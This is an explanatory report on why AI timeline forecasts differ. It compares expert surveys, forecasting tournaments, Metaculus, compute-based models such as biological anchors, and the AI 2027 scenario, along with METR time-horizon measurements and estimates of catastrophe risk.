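# Why quantitative forecasts and narrative scenarios disagree about transformative AI

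## What is being forecast, and what kinds of forecast are there?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Researchers, professional forecasters, economists and AI companies have tried to estimate when it might arrive, how much it would change the economy and how dangerous it would be. Some question large groups of people and combine the answers. Others build mathematical models from trends in computing power, and still others describe one possible future as a story with specific dates. Their estimates of when transformative AI will arrive differ by decades, and it is not obvious why.

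Figures from 2026 give an idea of how far apart panel forecasts and scenario writers are. In April and May, a standing panel of AI experts and forecasters answered questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that beats skilled professionals at nearly all non-physical work. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, assuming they do, a median year of 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). That spring, Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario that follows AI step by step to the automation of AI research, moved his median date for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). By November his group expected even faster progress. In *Q3.5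 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, and they put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

That last milestone is close to the panel's AGI, for which the median expert gave only a 25% chance by 2039, even assuming it comes this century. The two forecasts were made half a year apart, and news in that time may explain some of the difference. A new estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, influenced Lifland and colleagues most. It found that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. But Kokotajlo's mid-2028 date comes from the same season as the panel's 2050, so news can hardly explain the whole gap. Part of it may come from the difference in milestones, since automating coding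 is a much smaller achievement than AGI.

### The milestones

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, separates three stages that forecasters often treat as one. A capability exists once some system has it, probably inside the company that built it. Deployment comes when people use it widely in products and workflows. Social transformation begins when the effects appear in productivity, labour markets or national security.

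The milestones below are in roughly that order. Two of them come from the largest survey of AI researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). The automated coder comes from Kokotajlo's group, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives its current definition.

| Milestone | Condition | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | The leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Capability in one trade |
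| AGI, as the 2026 panel defines it | A commercial system outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | Capability, with a price limit and a product on sale |
| High-level machine intelligence | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Capability, physical work included |
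| Full automation of labour | For every occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers | Capability, physical work included |
| Transformative AI | AI has changed society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did | Social transformation |

Almost none of the forecasts cover the middle stage. The panel's definition of AGI comes closest because it requires the system to be on the market, but a product on the market may still have few users.

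High-level machine intelligence and full automation of labour are nearly the same milestone, but the first is defined by tasks and the second by occupations. For both, Grace and colleagues told respondents to "Think feasibility, not adoption." Sarma and colleagues describe full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment, which contradicts the wording respondents were given, though Grace and colleagues suspect that some respondents made the same mistake. The meaning of "high-level machine intelligence" has also changed. An earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used the term for machines that carry out most human professions as well as a typical human, which is much easier than doing every task better and more cheaply.

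Transformative AI is the vaguest of the five, and some modellers replace it with a number, such as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. It is also the only one that depends on how everybody else uses the technology. In American manufacturing, productivity gains came two to four decades after the first adoption of electricity, but ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. Sarma and colleagues point out that a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

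### Four ways to make a forecast

In a forecasting tournament, participants give probabilities for precisely worded questions, each with a fixed test for settling it, and may revise their judgments after arguing with one another. The tournament produces a probability for each person and for the group. Once the answers are known, the organisers score the forecasts, often by taking the squared distance between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If the event happened, a forecast of 80% gets a penalty of 0.04 and a forecast of 20% gets 0.64. The best-known participants are superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accuracy in earlier tournaments. Public platforms such as Metaculus work similarly but are open to anyone. Nobody can score a forecast about transformative AI in 2050 for a long time yet, and accuracy on short-term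 questions may or may not carry over to such forecasts.

An expert survey selects people for their knowledge of the field, regardless of their record as forecasters. Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in six leading AI venues. For each date question, respondents gave either the years by which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, or the chances of arrival within three periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three answers, then averaged the curves to produce a single distribution of dates. They acknowledge that their respondents, though experts in AI research, may lack skill in forecasting. A panel surveys the same people repeatedly, so researchers can see who has changed their mind. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is something of a hybrid, because experts, superforecasters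 and members of the public answer the same questions, some of which resolve within months.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes the basic idea of a compute-based model as estimating how much computing power AGI would take, then finding the year in which that much will be available. Early versions based the estimate of required computing power on the human brain. Later ones usually count effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by gains in software efficiency, so ten times the hardware and three times the efficiency make a thirtyfold increase. As a made-up example, if AGI needs a thousand times the effective compute of today's best system and effective compute grows tenfold a year, reaching that level takes three years. A requirement of a million times takes six. If effective compute only doubles each year, the same requirements take about ten and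 twenty years. Because small changes to an input can move the date a long way, modellers run the calculation many times with inputs drawn from a range, which again produces a distribution of dates.

Few modellers adopt that output as their own view. In the AI Futures Project's August 2026 update, Eli Lifland, who also co-wrote *AI 2027*, recalls that the earlier model had a median of December 2028 for a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone than the automated coder. His own median was 2030, because he expected the model to contain mistakes he could not yet identify. A forecaster's final view, after correcting for whatever the model leaves out, is called an all-things-considered forecast.

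A narrative scenario follows one specific course of events, with causes, actors and often dates. Its author repeatedly judges what would plausibly happen next, sometimes using a quantitative model to set the pace. The scenario normally has no probability attached. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an episode of the podcast AXRP, Lifland says that a vague account is more likely to be true, but a detailed one yields specific hypotheses, which are worth having even when any particular one is unlikely. A scenario can be unlikely as a whole even if its author makes the best guess at every step. For example, a story of ten steps, each 80% likely once the previous ones have happened, has about an 11% chance of coming true in full.

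### What a single date stands for

A date such as 2050 summarizes a probability distribution over years, and different summaries of the same distribution can be a decade apart. A hypothetical forecaster might give AGI a 45% chance of arriving in 2028, 15% in 2032, 20% in 2040 and 20% in 2070. The most likely year is then 2028, the median is 2032 and the mean is about 2039.

The mode, or single most likely year, is 2028, with 45% of the probability. The median, the year by which the chance of arrival reaches 50%, is 2032, which adds another 15% and brings the total to 60%. The mean, the average weighted by probability, is about 2039 because the outlying 2070 makes it much later. If 2070 is the case in which governments halt development for a generation, a forecast conditional on no halt leaves it out and scales up the other three probabilities until they add to 100%. The probability of 2028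 then rises to 56%, which makes it the median as well. The same forecaster could therefore report 2028, 2032 or 2039 without changing their beliefs.

Real forecasts of AI tend to be skewed the same way. Because AGI cannot arrive before today but has no latest possible arrival date, the mode usually comes before the median and the median before the mean. In the online discussion *It looks like AI 2027 was posted on April 3rd, 2025?*, one of AI 2027's authors explains that the scenario's timeline was faster than the authors' medians but close to most of their modes, which were around 2027 to 2028. Another participant objects that repeatedly choosing the most likely next event gives a date earlier than even the mode.

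A simple example illustrates the objection. Suppose a project has ten stages, each of which takes one month with 80% probability and a year otherwise. The most likely duration of each stage is one month, but the most likely total is 32 months rather than ten, because the most likely number of delayed stages is two.

The two forecasts that opened this section depend on different assumptions. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead now give their dates assuming that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. The panel's 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert gives that an 80% chance, so the panel's overall chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly half of 80%, or 40%. This is only approximate, because the two medians come from separate answers, but it puts the panel's overall 50% date some years after 2050 and makes the gap with the *AI 2027* group a little larger than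 it looks.

### METR's time horizon

Several of these forecasts use the 50% time horizon, both as a question for panels and as an input to models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed this measure, which rates an AI by the length of the tasks it can complete. A task's length is the time a skilled human needs to complete it, and the 50% time horizon is the length at which the AI succeeds half the time.

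METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks, and for most tasks takes the geometric mean of their successful times. The AI then attempts every task, typically six times. Finally METR fits a logistic curve, which can take the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time for the task, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% horizon: when t equals h, the formula gives one half. Reading the same curve at 80% gives the stricter 80% horizon. With β equal to 1, an AI with a 50% horizon of eight hours has an 80% horizon of two.

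The time horizon is based on how long tasks take a human, not how long an AI can work on its own, and the AI often finishes much faster. It also doesn't cover all the work a person could do in that time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares AI with people who have little background on the task, such as new hires, and most of its tasks are well defined, with results that software can check. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and results on individual tasks vary widely. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

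Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024, and had reached around 110 minutes with OpenAI's o3. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra complete tasks that take a human about a working week, and that the doubling time has fallen to 3.6 months. The update also included tasks that depend on judgment, and the models did worse on them. When METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

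A forecast needs more than a steady trend. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that multiplying task length by a given factor always adds the same difficulty. Difficulty for the AIs barely rose between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A forecast also needs an endpoint, and Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead cannot tell which time horizon would amount to an automated coder, or whether any finite one would.

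### Three explanations that come bundled together

The forecasts may differ because the methods do. The same person might reach different dates by answering a poll, running a model or writing a story. The forecasters' backgrounds may matter more than the method, since a published AI researcher, a superforecaster and the founder of an AI forecasting group bring different knowledge and habits to any format. Finally, the forecasts may reflect a real disagreement about mechanisms, such as whether AI that helps with AI research will make progress snowball, or how quickly firms will change the way they work once the technology exists.

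The effects of method, participants and beliefs about mechanisms are hard to separate because each method tends to attract different people. Surveys go to published researchers and tournaments draw superforecasters, while detailed models and scenarios come mostly from small groups who think the subject is urgent enough to spend years on. Someone who expects AGI in 2070 has less reason to write a month-by-month account of 2027. The panel's date of 2050 and the *AI 2027* group's dates therefore come from different methods, different people and probably different beliefs about mechanisms.

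These features do not always go together. On the panel, superforecasters answered the same AGI question as the experts and gave a median year of 2047, only three years earlier than the experts' median. Lifland has worked with nearly every method. He is a superforecaster, ranked first in a RAND forecasting initiative according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, and has built timelines models and co-written the scenario. His model and his own judgment differed by only a year or two on when a superhuman coder would arrive, which is small compared with a gap of two decades, though he is one person and built the model himself. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk. Differences in method or type of participant do not explain that kind of disagreement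 very well.

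## What do forecasting tournaments and expert surveys predict?

The best-known group forecasts about advanced AI come from a 2022 tournament, a 2023 survey of AI researchers, a panel that began in 2025 and the open platform Metaculus. The median dates range from 2027 to 2116, depending on the source and the milestone. Estimates of the chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity this century range from about 2% to 12%.

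### How the exercises work

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 and brought together superforecasters and experts. The superforecasters had a record of accuracy on questions that resolve within about two years, while the experts had studied particular dangers such as AI, nuclear weapons or biological threats. Over four stages, participants gave forecasts with written reasons, discussed them in teams and revised them. The organisers gave prizes for reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate, so in principle participants had no incentive to talk a teammate into a mistake.

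Rewarding accuracy is harder when a question resolves in 2100, so for dates after 2030 the organisers used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecasts and also guessed what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and the best guessers scored highest. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the organisers, reports some evidence that people who do this well are also better at short-range forecasting. Nobody knows whether they are also better at forecasting decades ahead. The method may also favour people who know one another. The two groups predicted experts' answers about equally well, but superforecasters scored higher overall because they were better at predicting other superforecasters.

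The format was demanding for the 169 participants. A commenter on the organisers' announcement noted that 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters dropped out. One participant recalled being on a team of about a dozen people, most with anonymous usernames, and waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time they had forgotten their original reasoning.

The expert panel asks respondents for less at a time but surveys them repeatedly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of experts and the general public, which the organisers plan to continue for three years. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports responses from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public in August and September 2025. The experts included 63 computer scientists (fewer than a quarter of the total), 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think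 tanks. "Expert" is therefore a broader category here than in the researcher survey, where everyone had published in a leading AI venue.

Some of the panel's questions have a measurable answer, such as the number of deaths from malaria. Others have no obvious test, so the organisers ask what the panel will conclude later. One question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and asked what percentage of panelists would pick each as the best match at the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported the average answer for rapid progress, 23%, as the chance that it would happen. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's…* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that the expected share of panelists choosing "rapid" is different from the probability of rapid progress. Someone who feels sure that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" should answer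 23%, even if they think rapid progress very unlikely. The institute accepted the point and revised both its report and its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*.

The panel's later question about AGI avoids this problem because panelists estimate the probability that more than half of them will agree that AGI exists. This measures expected agreement among experts rather than the arrival of AGI itself, so if the panel takes a few years to be convinced, its date for AGI will be a few years too late.

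The researcher survey had no team discussions and did not score respondents for accuracy. Metaculus scores its forecasters, but anyone can join and choose which questions to answer. A popular question can draw nearly two thousand forecasters, while some questions about the aftermath of AGI have fewer than forty.

### When might AGI arrive?

In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers for forecasts that assumed science would continue without major disruption. Their combined forecast was a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. For full automation of labour, the years were 2037 and 2116. The two milestones are nearly the same, so much of the 69-year gap between the 50% dates must come from the framing of the questions.

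These figures are old, since the researchers gave them before METR had published any time horizons. A similar survey only a year earlier had produced medians of 2060 and 2164. The first median moved by 13 years between the two surveys, and it may well have moved again since.

The panel's Wave 8 is much more recent, from April and May 2026. Its definition of AGI compares the AI with how well professionals performed in 2025, so the standard does not rise if AI helps them get better at their jobs. The definition also limits the AI's price to five times the cost of human labour, which excludes a system that can do everything but costs more than that.

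The experts' median year of 2050 assumes that the panel recognises AGI before 2100. On that assumption, the Forecasting Research Institute reports a wide spread, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The experts gave an 80% chance that the panel recognises AGI before 2100, so the overall chances are roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a conditional median of 2047.

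The groups differed more when the institute asked about a nearer milestone, an AI with an 80% time horizon of eight hours. The median superforecaster expected it in 2028, the median expert in 2030 and the median member of the public in 2037. All three groups expected the longest 80% horizon at the end of 2026 to be between three and four hours, up from an hour and a half when the survey opened. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR estimated that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had an 80% horizon of three hours and six minutes.

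Metaculus gives the earliest dates of the four. In a listing from some time after mid-May 2026, its median forecast for the first "general AI system" was November 2030, with half the probability between March 2028 and October 2036. About 1,900 people had made a forecast.

That system has to pass four tests, which a copy of the question in Longterm Wiki's *When Will the First General AI System Be Devised* sets out:

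- It must get through a two-hour conversation, with images and audio as well as text, in which judges try to expose it as a machine.
- Given the right robotic hardware and written instructions, it must assemble a complicated model car, a 1:8 scale Ferrari.
- It must average at least 90% on a large set of questions from many academic fields.
- It must also score highly on a set of programming problems, with one attempt at each.

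The Metaculus question is in some ways easier to satisfy than the panel's definition of AGI. One successful conversation and one assembled model Ferrari are enough, and the system does not have to be on sale, affordable or good at any job. But it must be able to work with physical objects, which the panel's definition does not require. An AI that could replace every accountant and lawyer would still fail the Metaculus question if it could not assemble the car.

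A related question about "weakly general AI" has no robotics requirement and sets easier tests. Its median is September 2027, with half the probability between September 2026 and November 2029. Forecasters on a third question expect the first superintelligent AI about 28 months after the weak version, though the middle half of that forecast runs from eight months to almost ten years. Adding 28 months to September 2027 gives January 2030, ten months before the median date for the general AI system in the first question, which is supposed to be less capable than a superintelligence. Medians don't add up exactly, and only 357 people answered the question about superintelligence, so the discrepancy may arise because different people answered each question. Forecasters may also think that robotics will progress slowly and that the first superintelligence might fail the robotics test.

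The platform's median is not very stable either. The wiki's copy from February 2026 gives a median of April 2033 for the first general AI system. An earlier reading of the same question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), gives April 2030, based on about 1,500 forecasters.

### How much would AI change?

A predicted date for AGI does not show how much difference AGI would make, so the panel uses the Technological Richter Scale, on which the statistician and writer Nate Silver ranks inventions by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7, a technology of the decade. Electricity is at level 8, a technology of the century, and agriculture is at level 9, a technology of the millennium. Level 10 is for something as momentous as the rise of humans.

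In Wave 8 the experts gave AI, on average, a 35% chance of reaching level 8 but no higher by 2040, 24% for level 9 and 11% for level 10, which leaves 30% for level 7 or below. The superforecasters' averages were almost the same, at 34%, 23% and 8.5%. Among people who had also answered nine months earlier, the public expected a lower level than the experts, with an average of 7.25 compared with 8.06.

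The experts' answers on impact are hard to reconcile with their answers on AGI. On average, they give a 35% chance that AI will matter at least as much as agriculture by 2040, but their median answers imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Part of the difference may be statistical, because a few very confident people can raise an average more than a median. Some experts also seem to believe that AI could matter as much as agriculture without meeting the panel's definition of AGI.

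The latest wave, from June and July 2026, was about benefits. The panel gave forecasts for worlds in which AI progress up to 2030 is slow or rapid. In the slow world AI is a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports these medians for the experts:

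| | Recent level | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria, 2050 | 2.5 million | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| US life expectancy, 2100 | 79 years | 85 years | 95 years |

Many forecasters doubted that new treatments from AI would do much to reduce deaths from these diseases in the near term, because poverty and weak health systems keep the death toll high.

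The growth forecasts are more modest than the rapid-progress scenario might suggest. In that scenario, the median expert expects advanced economies to grow by 5% in 2050, twenty years after machines have caught up with the best humans at nearly everything. That is two and a half times the rate of the past two decades, about 2% a year, whereas some modellers define transformative AI as a tenfold acceleration in growth. The experts give a one-in-ten chance of growth of 10% or more. For developing economies, they expect growth close to 6%, about the same as in the 2000s.

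Metaculus forecasters predict slightly higher growth, 7.4% for the world economy five years after AGI, but only 35 people contributed to that forecast. The panel also expects life satisfaction to stay almost flat, at about 5.5 on a scale from 0 to 10, however fast AI advances.

### How likely is a catastrophe?

The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000. The median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100 and a 3% chance that it will cause extinction. The superforecasters' medians were 2.13% and 0.38%. Only about 30 of the tournament's experts were AI specialists.

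The two groups disagreed most, in relative terms, about the near future. The experts put the probability of extinction by 2030 at 0.02%, two hundred times the superforecasters' 0.0001%. For extinction by 2100, the ratio is about eight. Probabilities this small are difficult to estimate, and a median of one in a million may reflect little more than a feeling that extinction will not happen.

Superforecasters gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe (the death of a tenth of humanity) this century, about twice the chance they gave AI. But they thought AI was five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction (the death of nearly everyone). When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce such risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

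Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the groups argued for four months without either side materially changing the other's views. Results so far don't show which group is right either, since the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found no correlation between accuracy on the short-run questions and beliefs about existential risk.

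The participants who did best at reciprocal scoring gave lower estimates. Among AI experts in the top fifth, the median estimate for extinction by 2100 was 0.24%, below the figure for superforecasters as a whole. Better forecasters may worry less, but this top fifth was just five people, and reciprocal scoring rewards knowing what other participants think rather than what AI will do.

Of the AI researchers Grace and colleagues surveyed a year later, 68.3% thought good long-term outcomes from AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good outcomes. Depending on the question's wording, between 37.8% and 51.4% of all respondents put the chance of human extinction, or something equally bad, at 10% or higher, so the wording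 affected whether the median answer reached 10%.

The expert panel forecast the risk of an AI catastrophe in Wave 9, in May and June 2026, using nearly the same definition of catastrophe as the tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert gives AI a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100 if progress to 2030 is slow, and a 10% chance if it is rapid. These figures are close to the tournament's medians for superforecasters and AI experts, respectively, which suggests that some of the old disagreement may have been about how capable AI would become. This inference is tentative because the panel has different members and answered four years later.

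The panel thought smaller disasters were much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster 70%, that by the end of 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The public was the least worried group on this question, at 35%. Forecasters most often had cyberattacks or AI errors in critical infrastructure in mind. Experts also thought rapid progress would be bad for democracy, and gave roughly a one in four chance that at least two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will have turned authoritarian by 2040.

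On Metaculus, 168 forecasters put the chance that humans will be extinct five years after AGI at 1%. The tournament experts' estimate was higher, at 3%, but their question covered everything up to 2100, including the possibility that AGI never comes, whereas the Metaculus question assumes that AGI arrives and covers only the five years after it.

The table lists the main forecasts. For dates, the spread is the range from the 25th to the 75th percentile unless otherwise noted.

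| Source | Date | Participants | Outcome | Median | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 tournament | June–October 2022 | 30 AI experts, 88 superforecasters | AI causes a catastrophe by 2100 | Experts 12%, superforecasters 2.13% | Top fifth at reciprocal scoring: 3% and 1.82% |
| 2022 tournament | June–October 2022 | 29 AI experts, 88 superforecasters | AI causes extinction by 2100 | Experts 3%, superforecasters 0.38% | Top fifth at reciprocal scoring: 0.24% and 0.088% |
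| Grace and colleagues | 2023 | AI researchers (2,778 in the whole survey) | High-level machine intelligence | 2047 | 10% chance by 2027 |
| Grace and colleagues | 2023 | AI researchers (2,778 in the whole survey) | Full automation of labour | 2116 | 10% chance by 2037 |
| Expert panel, Wave 8 | April–May 2026 | Experts and superforecasters | AGI, assuming it comes before 2100 | Experts 2050, superforecasters 2047 | Experts: 2039 to 2065 |
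| Expert panel, Wave 9 | May–June 2026 | Experts | AI causes a catastrophe by 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid | – |
| Metaculus | After mid-May 2026 | About 1,800 forecasters | Weakly general AI | September 2027 | September 2026 to November 2029 |
| Metaculus | After mid-May 2026 | About 1,900 forecasters | General AI system | November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 |

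## What do compute-based models predict, and what drives their results?

Compute-based models have produced median dates for advanced AI ranging from 2027 to 2053. When Sarma and colleagues reviewed these models in early 2026, the models' central estimates were in the 2030s, somewhat earlier than the researcher survey's estimate of 2047. Anyone can change a model's inputs one at a time to see what the date depends on, which isn't possible with a poll.

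### The common recipe

Modellers look for the year in which effective compute reaches the amount a milestone needs. Epoch AI's *direct approach interactive model*, an online calculator from a research group that tracks trends in AI, has four inputs:

- spending on training an AI
- the amount of computation a dollar buys
- the pace at which better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given result
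- the computation that the milestone requires

The first two give the physical computation available each year, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. Adjusting for better algorithms turns this into effective compute. If effective compute grows by a constant factor each year, the wait is

years = log(R / E) / log(g)

where R is the requirement, E is the effective compute available today and g is the yearly growth factor.

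If effective compute grows tenfold a year, overestimating the compute requirement by a factor of a hundred makes the forecast two years too late, whether the true wait is three years or thirty. An error in the growth rate adds more years the longer the wait is. Assuming growth of 3.2 times a year when the true rate is tenfold doubles the predicted wait, so ten years become twenty.

### Biological anchors

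Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, published the most influential early model in 2020. The most advanced AI of the time, OpenAI's GPT-3, had taken about 10^23 FLOP to train. Nobody knew how much computation training AGI would take, so Cotra made several guesses based on biology, called "biological anchors", and gave each a weight. The most natural guesses started from the computing power of the human brain and differed in how far ahead the AI would have to plan, from seconds to years. Another used the computation done by all animal brains over the course of evolution, which she estimated by counting only nematodes because she treated the contribution of other animals as negligible.

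Her median was 2053. In 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, she moved it to 2040.

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published on Astral Codex Ten in February 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander thinks Cotra's report got most of the hard parts right, including that AI would improve smoothly as companies built bigger data centres. He thinks one bad input made its forecast date wrong. He relies on a 2025 report card by John Crox, who compared the model's inputs with Epoch AI's later data. Cotra's figures for spending and chip prices were close. She ignored the growing length of training runs, but her larger mistake was assuming that software efficiency would improve by 30% a year, when it improved by about 200%. Overall, she expected effective compute to grow 3.6 times a year, and it grew 10.7 times.

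A rough calculation shows how much this matters. By Alexander's account, AI had about twelve orders of magnitude to cross after GPT-3, a factor of 10^12. Dividing that by different growth rates gives these waits:

| Assumption | Yearly growth in effective compute | Years to cross the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's inputs | 3.6 times | 22 |
| The same, with only software progress corrected | 8.3 times | 13 |
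| Epoch AI's data for every input | 10.7 times | 12 |

Cotra's actual calculation was more elaborate and gave a later date, but the table shows that software progress accounts for nearly all of the error. The biological guesses attracted most of the ridicule but hardly affected the forecast. Alexander reports that using only the most plausible guess, a human brain that plans hours to days ahead, barely changes the result, because the extreme guesses on either side cancel out.

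The 30% came mainly from one paper, which measured how much less computation was needed each year to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The computation needed halved about every 16 months, or an improvement of 68% a year. Cotra chose a slower rate because she reasoned that researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark, but not for a transformative AI that nobody has built. Later research found that software progress is up to ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and AlexNet's task was easy. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on this input than on any other.

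The blogger nostalgebraist came close to spotting the problem, arguing that an elaborate model can depend mainly on one or two inputs and that many of Cotra's were loose guesses. Nostalgebraist thought the most important input was Moore's law, the long decline in the cost of computing, and mentioned software progress only briefly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, distrusted the whole approach because he expected a new paradigm to make the calculation irrelevant. Alexander sees no such paradigm so far, though Yudkowsky was right that a forecast of the 2050s was too late.

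The model was also overconfident, giving less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the typical forecast of 2026. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, pointed out that Cotra had used single values for inputs such as software progress, where a range would have been better. Running a model thousands of times does not capture uncertainty about an input that stays the same in every run.

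### What Davidson's takeoff model added

In Cotra's model, AI has no effect on the speed of AI research. In a 2023 model by Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, AI gradually takes over the work of improving chips and software, so effective compute grows faster, which allows AI to take over more of the work. Davidson's model therefore estimates how long takeoff lasts as well as when AGI arrives. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* lets readers run his model with their own inputs.

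Software efficiency has recently been growing about threefold a year. If AI made software progress twice as fast, efficiency would grow ninefold a year, and effective compute would grow about 32-fold instead of 10.7-fold. A thousandfold gap in effective compute would then close in two years rather than three.

Davidson's median for AGI was 2043, ten years earlier than Cotra's. When Crox put Epoch AI's growth rates into the same model, the date became 2030, so correcting the inputs changed the date more than adding the feedback did. Alexander also notes that AI had barely begun to speed up its own development by early 2026, so feedback cannot explain why progress had been faster than both models predicted. Later models added more feedback loops. In *GATE* (2025), for example, economic growth also pays for more investment in AI.

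### The dispute over the *AI 2027* model

In 2025, *AI 2027* based its date for a superhuman coder largely on METR's time horizon rather than on estimates of the brain's computation. It estimated the horizon such a coder would need and extended the trend to that point. The horizon doubled at a steady rate in some runs of the model, but in many others each doubling took 10% less time than the one before.

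That June, the blogger titotal published a long critique, much of it about this faster-than-exponential curve. The doublings shorten so quickly that the horizon becomes infinite after a limited time. If the first takes five months, then all of them together take

5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 50 months

and the starting point has little influence on the date:

| Growth needed in the time horizon | Steady five-month doublings | Each doubling 10% shorter |
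|---|---|---|
| About 1,000 times (10 doublings) | 50 months | 33 months |
| About 1,000,000 times (20 doublings) | 100 months | 44 months |

With the second curve, overestimating today's horizon by a factor of a thousand would make the predicted date less than a year too early. Titotal objected that the choice of curve largely predetermined the result, and that the curve fitted past measurements badly.

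The authors expected the trend to bend upwards because an AI that beats humans at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon, which steady doubling never reaches. They also thought that later doublings might be easier, since someone who can manage a one-month project can probably manage a two-month one. Fithian's reanalysis of METR's tasks found the opposite for tasks of up to a few hours, but this is weak evidence about projects that last months.

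Measurements since then have mostly favoured the authors. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. METR's latest figure is shorter still, at 3.6 months (about 110 days). These figures fit a curve that keeps getting steeper, but they also fit one or two jumps to a faster steady rate. Alexander sees a single break in the trend around 2024, when companies began letting models use more computation to reason before answering.

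A newer objection is that the measurements exaggerate what AI can do at work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares forecasts with data from inside OpenAI and Google on the research tasks their AIs complete 80% of the time. Extrapolations of METR's trend give horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's, and the *AI 2027* curve gives horizons more than 110 times as long as either. A constant gap of 33 times would delay a forecast by only five doublings, or a year and a half at the current pace. However, Naam finds that the gap is growing, which would mean that ability on real work is improving more slowly than METR's trend.

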